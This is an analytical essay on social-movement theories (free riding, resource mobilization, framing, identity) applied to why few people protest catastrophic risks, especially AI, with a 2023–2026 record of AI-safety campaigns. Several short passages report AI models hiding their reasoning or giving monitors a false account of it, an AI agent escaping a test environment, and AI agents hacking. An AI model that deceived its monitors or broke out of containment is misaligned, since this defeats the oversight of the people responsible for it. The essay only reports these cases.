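Someone can agree with specialists about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and still not protest. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) write in *The social psychology of protest* that "grievances abound while protest does not". Klandermans (2015) reports in *Collective Action* that in surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, only 6% to 7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year.

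### Free riding

The economist Mancur Olson described the basic problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law against pollution cleans the air for everyone, including people who did nothing to help pass it. A self-interested person therefore does best by letting others do the work.

Suppose a campaign would, if it succeeded, lower every American's risk of dying in some catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, as US agencies typically assume, success is worth $10,000 to each person. Suppose also that one more marcher raises the chance of success by one in a million. For that marcher:

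benefit of marching = $10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.01

cost of marching = one afternoon, or about $50

If the campaign succeeds, she gets the $10,000 benefit whether or not she marched, so marching is worth only a cent to her. The size of the danger hardly matters, because even if the campaign would save her from certain death, a reduction in risk a thousand times as large, marching would be worth only $10 to her.

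Olson thought large groups would have the most trouble organizing. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay the whole cost, and the others notice who isn't helping. Neither is likely in a group of millions. Hazards that threaten everyone should then be among the hardest to organize against, since no campaign can reserve the benefit for its members. The opponents are often a small group, such as a few oil or AI companies. Each would bear a large share of the cost of regulation, so each has good reason to pay for lobbying.

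But the example works only if people are almost entirely selfish. The march is worth a cent to each of about 340 million Americans, or $3.4 million in total. Anyone who cares about a stranger even 1/68,000 as much as about herself should go. Slightly altruistic people therefore have the most reason to act on the most widely shared hazards, and Olson's argument can't explain why they stay at home.

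Olson's own solution was selective incentives, benefits that only participants receive. *Micromobilization*, a university textbook chapter, gives the example of Cesar Chavez, who drew farm workers into his movement with a credit union and a consumer cooperative. The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected that somebody has to pay for the incentives, and people can free ride on those payments too.

If people free ride, they should be less likely to march when they expect a large crowd. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) tested this on adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne around the climate strike of September 20, 2019. The researchers gave randomly chosen participants information that changed their beliefs about how many others would go, and later asked who had gone. Raising someone's estimate of turnout by one percentage point lowered that person's chance of marching by about two-thirds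 of a percentage point. An earlier experiment by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, on a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong, also found that people were less likely to go when they expected higher turnout.

Klandermans, like Meyer and Imig, expects the opposite, because a small turnout seems unlikely to achieve anything. Both views could be right for protests of different sizes, since one more marcher may make a protest of fifty worth holding but adds very little to one of a hundred thousand.

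### What else a movement needs

**Resource mobilization.** Sociologists had long assumed that movements grow out of grievances. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, cited several studies that found little or no link between deprivation and protest. They were willing to assume that there is "always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement, and that the money, labor and organization available to it vary. In their account, outsiders can provide much of these resources.

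McCarthy and Zald's example was the campaign for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Senior citizens joined lobbying groups only after a bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that older people weren't complaining. A group created by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, organized them. This shows that organizers can come before a movement, but not that they can build one without a grievance, since the elderly did need money for medical care. McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial, and relied mostly on left-wing American groups.

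**Political opportunity.** In his 1982 study of the Black civil rights movement, Doug McAdam agreed that organization mattered but denied that outsiders had supplied it. As cotton farming declined, Black families moved to northern cities, where their votes could decide close elections. The federal government also wanted to look better abroad during the Cold War. Black churches, colleges and local civil rights groups grew. In Montgomery, Alabama, where the first mass protest began in 1955, clergy recruited from the pulpit and church finance committees collected the money. McAdam found that outside donations mostly rose after the protests began. He added that people had to come to believe they could change things.

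In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford argued that campaigners have three framing tasks: to explain what is wrong and who is to blame, to propose a remedy, and to give people a reason to act. Many of their examples came from the nuclear disarmament movement. Its activists agreed that nuclear war would be a disaster, but some blamed the technology, others the superpowers' rivalry or the arms industry, so they wanted different remedies. Benford later wrote that activists who dwelt on how terrible a nuclear war would be could leave people feeling that nothing would help. An accurate account of a hazard's size may therefore discourage people from acting.

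A broad frame can also hold a coalition together. In *Mesomobilization Contexts*, Gerhards and Rucht found that "master frames" linked many groups with different concerns in two West German protest campaigns. Most of this evidence comes from leaflets, interviews and fieldwork among activists. It is better at showing how campaigners argue than whether their arguments get people to protest.

**Suddenly imposed grievances.** In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and about 150,000 people temporarily left their homes. Edward Walsh (1981) pointed out that protest groups formed after the accident in communities that had shown little interest in nuclear power, so discontent can't be treated as constant. Little radiation escaped, and nobody has firmly linked any deaths to the accident, so the protests owed little to the size of the harm. Cable, Walsh and Warland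 (1988) compared activists from four of the groups. In two of the communities, recruitment depended less on existing social networks, perhaps because the accident motivated people whom friends and organizers would usually have had to persuade.

Even there, only 13% of the residents who agreed with one group's goals took part in its activities. *Micromobilization* calls the other 87% free riders, but their own explanations mostly suggest other reasons. Only 5% thought others could do the job, while 8% said nobody had invited them. Another 26% had never heard of the group, so they can't have decided to let it do the work. Some people may have been embarrassed to admit to free riding, and the 18% who mentioned family and personal matters may include a few of them.

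In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest in a problem goes through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists worry. Then an event alarms the public, who expect a quick solution. Next they learn how much money and sacrifice the solution would require, and after that they lose interest, often as another problem takes over. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programs that governments created for it survive. Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than most, partly because pollution threatens nearly everyone, but in Mancur Olson's theory a danger shared that widely makes people hard to organize.

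Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk replied in 1988 that problems compete for attention rather than passing through stages on their own. Space on front pages, in committee hearings and in foundation budgets is limited, as are people's time and sympathy. The number of problems that get attention therefore depends on the space available, however many serious ones exist. Dramatic new problems have an advantage, which they can lose through repetition. Neither article tested its claims systematically. The study of disaster relief during the Olympics comes closest to testing Hilgartner and Bosk's claims, and supports them.

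### From sympathy to the street

On October 29, 1983, about 550,000 people, nearly 4% of the Dutch population, demonstrated in The Hague against NATO's planned missiles. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of a community near Amsterdam before and after the march. In their 1987 account, they distinguish four steps toward taking part, and people can drop out at each of them.

| Step | Share of those remaining who took it | Left out of every 100 residents |
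|---|---|---|
| Sympathized with the campaign | 74% | 74 |
| Received some kind of appeal to go | About three-quarters | 56 |
| Wanted to go | About one-sixth | 9 |
| Went | About one-third | 3 |

In fact, 4% went. The table gives a slightly lower figure because its fractions are rounded. The sample was also small, so the last two steps depend on only a few people.

By far the largest loss came at the third step. Out of every 100 residents, about 47 sympathized and received an appeal but didn't want to go. If the campaign had won over the 26% who didn't sympathize and the other shares had stayed the same, turnout would have risen by only about a third, whereas doubling the share who wanted to go would have doubled it. When most people already think a hazard is serious, convincing the rest may therefore do little to raise turnout.

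People could join the march without believing it would stop the missiles, as long as they thought it might push the Dutch government to do more against the arms race. They usually knew others who were going, and friends, relatives and neighbors mattered more than contact with a peace organization.

The time it takes to participate can't be the whole explanation, because people also fail to follow through on signing a petition, which takes very little. In a follow-up study of a petition against the missiles, 18.2% of those who had intended to sign changed their minds within months, and 14.8% of the rest never got around to it, so about 30% of the intended signers didn't sign. Apart from weak commitment, the main reasons were a lack of support from people around them and a lack of contact with others who had signed.

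In *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, Van Laer (2017) applied the same approach to a national climate demonstration in Belgium, using data on 2,100 people who went or might have gone. Personal networks and views about the issue both affected who took part, but at different stages.

### Injustice, efficacy and identity

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined results from 182 samples to measure how strongly three beliefs or feelings correlate with collective action: that one's group is suffering an injustice, that the group can change things by acting together (efficacy), and that one belongs to the group (identity). The table shows the average correlation for each.

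| Predictor | All studies | Intention to act | Actual behavior | Incidental disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An incidental disadvantage comes from a particular event or decision, such as a rise in tuition fees or a plan to build a wind farm nearby. A structural disadvantage, such as discrimination against women, is part of how a society works.

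All three correlations are moderate, and weaker for what people did than for what they said they would do. Squaring the correlations for behavior shows that, taken separately, injustice accounts for about 4% of the variation, efficacy for about 6% and identity for about 9%. A larger synthesis has since produced nearly the same correlations for behavior.

van Zomeren and colleagues think identity matters most because it also strengthens the other two. They estimated the size of each link from 27 samples that had measured all three. Identity had a direct effect of 0.21 on action, and smaller effects that ran through injustice and efficacy:

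0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28) ≈ 0.34

More than a third of the total therefore comes from making people feel wronged or capable. Studies that allowed some causal inference gave similar results to those that didn't, which is some evidence that the three cause action. But injustice had a stronger effect in experiments than in other studies (0.50 against 0.31), and signing a petition in a laboratory is much easier than spending a day at a march.

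Perceived injustice predicted action better when studies measured anger or resentment (0.49) than when they measured only the judgment that something was unfair (0.34). It also predicted action better in younger samples, which is consistent with the climate strikers being young.

The meta-analysis by van Zomeren and colleagues does not directly test whether the size of a hazard affects mobilization. It excluded studies of objective conditions, partly because historical research had found the link between such conditions and collective action "elusive and weak at best". It also counted only protest by groups with a shared disadvantage. A hazard that threatens all of humanity does not put one group at a disadvantage, and the people who might be to blame would die in the catastrophe too. Young climate strikers partly solved this problem by presenting themselves as the generation that would be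 harmed by their elders' emissions.

### The theories against the five hazards

Each of the theories fits at least one of the five hazards and has trouble with another.

| Theory | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Asteroids: one government could afford the search alone | Climate change: 4.4 million people marched in a day for a benefit everyone would share |
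| Resource mobilization | AI: groups that organize protests over extinction have little money, and their marches are small | Climate change: foundation giving more than doubled after 2020 while the marches shrank |
| Political opportunity | Nuclear war: the Freeze grew while experts and officials were divided over arms control | Pandemics: no mass movement backed President Biden's $65 billion plan when it was before Congress |
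| Framing | Asteroids: campaigners have nobody to blame | AI: campaigners name the companies and demand a pause, but few people march |
| Suddenly imposed grievances | Pandemics: large crowds opposed new restrictions | Nuclear war: the Cuban missile crisis did not start a new movement |
| Issue-attention cycle | Nuclear war: the public lost interest in the 1980s, but expert programs survived | Climate change: news coverage peaked in 2007 and 2009, then reached a record in 2021 |

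A defender of any of these theories could explain away the mismatch. Climate foundations mostly paid for clean energy, so the marches didn't have those resources. Supporters of Biden's plan had an opportunity but no organization. The missile crisis lasted only 13 days, and Downs allowed that old problems could sometimes recapture the public's interest. These replies are all reasonable, but if defenders can always add a missing factor from another theory, no evidence can prove their own theory wrong. Meyer, who explains the Freeze largely by political opportunity, warned with William Gamson in 1996 that the concept was becoming a sponge that soaked up every part of a movement's surroundings.

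The objection applies most strongly to accounts of famous movements, because they leave out places that had resources, opportunities and a good slogan but no protests. McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid this problem in a 2012 book by choosing 20 American communities that faced risky energy projects, such as gas terminals, whether or not anyone there had opposed the plans. They found much less protest than the literature on movements would suggest.

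Measuring people's views before a protest also helps. The Dutch study could have found that nearly all sympathizers who received an appeal wanted to go, and the German experiment could have found that people are more eager to march when they expect a higher turnout. These studies' results deserve more weight than any row in the table. But they explain who joins a march that somebody has already organized, and are less useful for explaining why there was such a march for climate change and not for pandemic prevention.

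### Threat as a cause of protest

The theories of the 1970s and 1980s treated grievances as constant, so they gave danger little role in explaining protest. Sociologists have since returned to threat, meaning the harm people expect if they do nothing. Paul Almeida studied protest in El Salvador from 1962 to 1981. Unions, student groups and church groups formed while the military government tolerated them. When the government turned to repression, the same organizations led more radical protests. Threat did cause protest in this case, but through organizations formed in safer times.

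Rachel Einwohner's *Hope and Honor* (2022) examines responses to extreme threat by comparing Jewish resistance in the ghettos of Warsaw, Vilna and Łódź during the Holocaust. By the autumn of 1942, the Germans had deported most residents of the Warsaw ghetto to their deaths. Many of those who remained concluded that they would die whatever they did, and they rose up in April 1943. In Vilna, an underground group planned an uprising, but most residents still hoped to survive by working and didn't join. Łódź, which was more isolated from outside news, had no armed uprising.

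The danger was similar in all three ghettos, but people understood it differently. Armed revolt under occupation is very different from a march in a democracy, and hunger, weapons and local leaders also affected what people could do. Still, the comparison suggests that even a threat of certain death leads to collective resistance only if people believe it is real and have given up on safer ways to survive.

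Frightening people about a more distant danger seems to have modest effects. In a 2024 study, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to arouse negative emotions about climate change increased willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. None of the 11 increased how much people did of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several reduced it.

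## What the explanations predict for AI safety

Campaigns over the dangers of AI began in 2023, decades after researchers proposed most of the explanations above, so nobody designed the explanations to fit these campaigns. AI is therefore a fairer test than the Freeze or the climate strikes, as long as each explanation rules out some possible outcomes.

| If protest depends on | Protest over AI should | Evidence against this would be |
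|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Grow as expert estimates of the danger rise | A jump in protest while estimates barely change |
| Values | Grow when the harm looks unfair and the government looks responsible | Growth while opinions about unfairness and responsibility stay the same |
| Organization | Follow money, allied groups and splits among elites | Large campaigns by beginners with little money |
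| Sudden grievances | Gather around layoffs, data centers or an accident | An abrupt harm with an obvious culprit that draws no protest |
| The attention cycle | Surge, then decline as people learn what a solution would cost | Growth that lasts for years |

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Expert estimates may have risen since 2022, but nobody seems to have asked similar experts the same question about extinction every year. The tournament's 3% and the AI researchers' 5% a year later were estimates of different outcomes. PauseAI's sign-ups surged in September 2026, and no new survey of experts seems to have prompted the surge. That month Evan Hubinger, who heads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at over 10% within a decade. Irreplaceable used his post to recruit for its October walkout. Geoffrey Hinton had given similar odds earlier without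 any comparable response. Publicity for an estimate therefore seems to affect mobilization more than a change in the estimate does.

The evidence on values is indirect. Friedman's respondents ranked AI low for both unfairness and government responsibility in 2017, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes a later poll of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. Data centers raise the question of fairness directly, since residents put up with the noise while the owners often get tax breaks. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas in November 2026, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere*).

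Values explain the small size of the extinction marches less well, because few harms could be more unfair than a company killing people who never agreed to the risk. Perhaps most people don't expect that to happen, but then the marches are small because of people's beliefs about likelihood rather than their values.

The organizational explanation has a mixed record. Groups that protest over extinction have little money and draw small crowds, as the theory predicts. Unions would be the most useful allies on jobs, but many see reasons to support the AI industry, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). But Irreplaceable's walkout brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI's office, even though it had established partners such as National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement.

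The data center campaigns are a harder case for this theory. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 participants, many of whom had never tried to influence local government before. Participants coordinated on Signal and Facebook, requested public records, and raised money by selling yard signs and T-shirts. One phoned 55 to 70 attorneys to find someone to represent the group. In 2026, local voters in the United States decided 47 ballot measures on data centers by November 4, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

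These beginners did get advice from statewide coalitions. The interviews also covered only places where people had organized, so they can't show how many towns faced a data center and did nothing.

The sudden-grievance explanation has the best record of the five, mainly because of data centers. A developer's application arrives abruptly and names a company. But the opposition has since spread to places without an immediate grievance. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium in November although it had no applications for the large facilities it restricted.

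Layoffs have produced less protest than this explanation suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2019 that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that was only a forecast. Some of the clearest protests have come from workers who already had a union and an employer to bargain with, such as Hollywood writers in 2023. In May 2026, members of the New York Times Guild rallied for protections against AI, but they also wanted better pay, health care and hybrid work, according to a photo caption in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026).

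Accidents have so far mobilized insiders more than crowds. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of development. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) links the letter to a security incident at OpenAI. No large street protest seems to have followed that summer. The surge in sign-ups came in September, when reports of hacking by AI agents coincided with a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

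The attention cycle fits 2023 better than it fits the whole period. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May that year, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and that the Bletchley Park summit in November hardly raised them. But a much larger wave followed in 2026, and after three months it is impossible to say whether it will fade. If the London marches of autumn 2027 are smaller than those of 2026 while researchers are still giving the same warnings, that would support the theory.

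### Patterns that several explanations share

Almost any of these explanations can account for what happened in September 2026. The warnings came suddenly, exposed a split among elites, and made the risk look like something companies were imposing on everyone. They also gave people a vivid example to remember, which the availability heuristic depends on. The success of the data center campaigns fits nearly as many explanations, because residents had a sudden grievance, a complaint about fairness, and a council that could block the projects.

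Layoffs may provide a better test because two of the explanations make different predictions about them. If AI causes mass layoffs and most unions do not respond, the theory of sudden grievances still predicts protest, whereas resource mobilization predicts little protest until the unions or some other organization gets involved.

Researchers could also learn more from data centers by comparing towns that organized against them with towns that didn't, as McAdam and Boudet did for energy projects.

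### Warnings from inside the companies

Political opportunity theory also makes a prediction for 2027, because elites are now openly divided over AI. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Its 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

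*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted more oversight, which puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill in September. One of them, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

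Some employees also disagree with their own executives. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer think the strongest unreleased models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said some models hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would choose profit over safety.

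Anonymous sources can't show what share of employees hold these views, and worried people probably have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the July letter and the endorsements of the bill have names on them, so the disagreement is real, though its extent is unclear.

The situation resembles 1980, when arms control experts who were losing influence in Washington turned to the public. Irreplaceable makes this comparison on its recruiting page, which puts the insiders' warnings above a tribute to the antinuclear rally of June 1982. However, most of the insiders have not called for marches. The July letter addresses the US government, and the companies' proposals are mainly for other companies.

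The division does not yet appear to have increased turnout. PauseAI marched in London three days before the Axios report appeared. The march on December 5, after the report, drew hundreds of people, no more than the earlier one. This is weak evidence, because different groups organized the two marches and people may need longer than two weeks to respond.

The companies' proposals could even reduce protest. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes. If the public concludes that the companies are handling the problem, Meyer's account of antinuclear protest predicts that protest will decline, as it did after Reagan adopted the protesters' language. The attention cycle also predicts a decline. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask former marchers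 whether they felt reassured or were put off by the cost of a slowdown.

### Extinction or everyday harms?

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings have failed to produce sustained mobilization because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI.

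In October 2025, a survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short AI safety messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3). Like Friedman's survey, this format forced people to make trade-offs.

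Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want a public movement, and agencies that develop messages benefit if messages matter. That doesn't make the result wrong, but there are other reasons to interpret it cautiously.

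The scores are relative, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction. The test measured average appeal, whereas movements start with unusual people. If a warning about extinction persuaded only one American in a thousand to march, about 340,000 people would turn up, hundreds of times as many as at any AI march so far, but a sample of 1,063 would include only about one of them. The paper says in a footnote that members of the AI safety community, including its authors, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger".

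The focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain rather than join a campaign.

The antinuclear movement is a problem for this argument because it mobilized a million people against a danger that could kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the destruction of the Second World War was still in living memory. That could explain why older people marched in 1982, but marchers under 36 were born after the war.

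The sign-ups of September 2026, after the paper came out, also count against its argument because they followed blunt warnings of extinction. They might still fit the argument if the hacking reports had made the danger feel concrete. Nobody knows how many of the new supporters will stay.

Others object that extinction warnings might distract people from harms that AI is already causing. The editors of *Nature* made this complaint in 2023, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing.

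The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was slight and in the other direction. Whichever headlines they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

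The complaint that warnings about extinction distract people from problems like bias looks mostly wrong on this evidence, at least for a single set of headlines. Months of coverage could have a different effect, since newspapers have limited space and a story about extinction may replace one about bias.

The two studies are compatible, because a warning about extinction can make people more afraid without giving them as strong a reason to act as a warning about their job does. But neither observed anyone joining a movement. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article doesn't report the effect. A better test would send different invitations to randomly chosen people before a real march and then find out who went, much as the researchers did for the German climate strike.

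### What a broad coalition might win

Irreplaceable plans to use both kinds of message. Its *Our Plan* starts in 2026 with anger about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs and children, and ends with federal legislation by 2030 that would include a legal barrier against AI that endangers humanity. The group sums up its demands as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the slowdown is explicitly about existential risk.

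People worried about extinction may lose their partners once those partners' own demands are met. The table shows how differently the possible victories would affect the risk of extinction. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Victory | Who would be satisfied | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| An end to tax breaks for data centers | Local taxpayers | Very small |
| A local moratorium on data centers | People living nearby | Small if developers build elsewhere |
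| Age limits on chatbots | Many parents | Almost none |
| Safety tests and independent audits before release | Parents and some extinction campaigners | Depends on what the tests cover |
| A ban on superintelligence | Extinction campaigners | Large if countries enforce it worldwide |

The first victories on the list are also the easiest to win. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would impose the ban and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

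Trippenbach and colleagues are more hopeful about the demands in the middle. They argue that public anger over teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots could lead to mandatory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which governments could later use against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, since separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became one agenda. They acknowledge that campaigns could instead achieve only symbolic measures such as content warnings.

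Even the stronger version has a gap, because laws that apply when a company releases a model would not cover one it keeps for its own use. According to Mills, insiders are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A coalition could therefore win strict testing of consumer chatbots while the most capable systems were exempt.

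But a narrow campaign might win nothing. Engelfried (2026) points out in *The data center backlash that's uniting America* that data center opponents have won in both Republican and Democratic areas, which few climate campaigns have done. Extinction-risk campaigners who work with these opponents gain a hearing from politicians who would otherwise ignore them. The campaigners could reduce the risk of shallow victories by agreeing on a shared bill with their partners before any partner has won its own demand.

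### Could specialists manage without a movement?

Astronomers got governments to search for asteroids without any marches, partly because the search was cheap, threatened no industry and had a numerical target. OpenAI's proposal would give AI safety something like that target. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

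Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. It comes from the loss, a number that companies track in the first stage of training:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if there were eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

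Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing its own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that the measure has three drawbacks. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. Companies could also game it, and a limit on the earlier stage would encourage them to put more effort into the later one. Astronomers never had to account for such responses, because measuring an asteroid doesn't change it.

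The larger difficulty is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors, even though every company would benefit if all of them slowed down. This is Olson's free-rider problem, but among only a handful of firms, and Olson thought small groups were more likely to cooperate than large ones. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment there. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The July letter gives competitive pressure between companies and between countries as the reason for asking governments to help.

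When few voters care about an issue, organized interests usually decide it. That helped the astronomers who worked on asteroid hazards, because nobody lobbied against them. On AI, it favors companies that can spend over $100 million on elections, unless their own specialists persuade them to accept limits. Some of those specialists have considerable influence. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

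Specialists sometimes prevail even when companies profit from a hazard. Arms manufacturers made money from nuclear weapons, yet the number of warheads has fallen sharply since the 1980s. But governments owned those weapons and could agree to scrap them, with inspectors to check, whereas AI models belong to the companies that make them. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.
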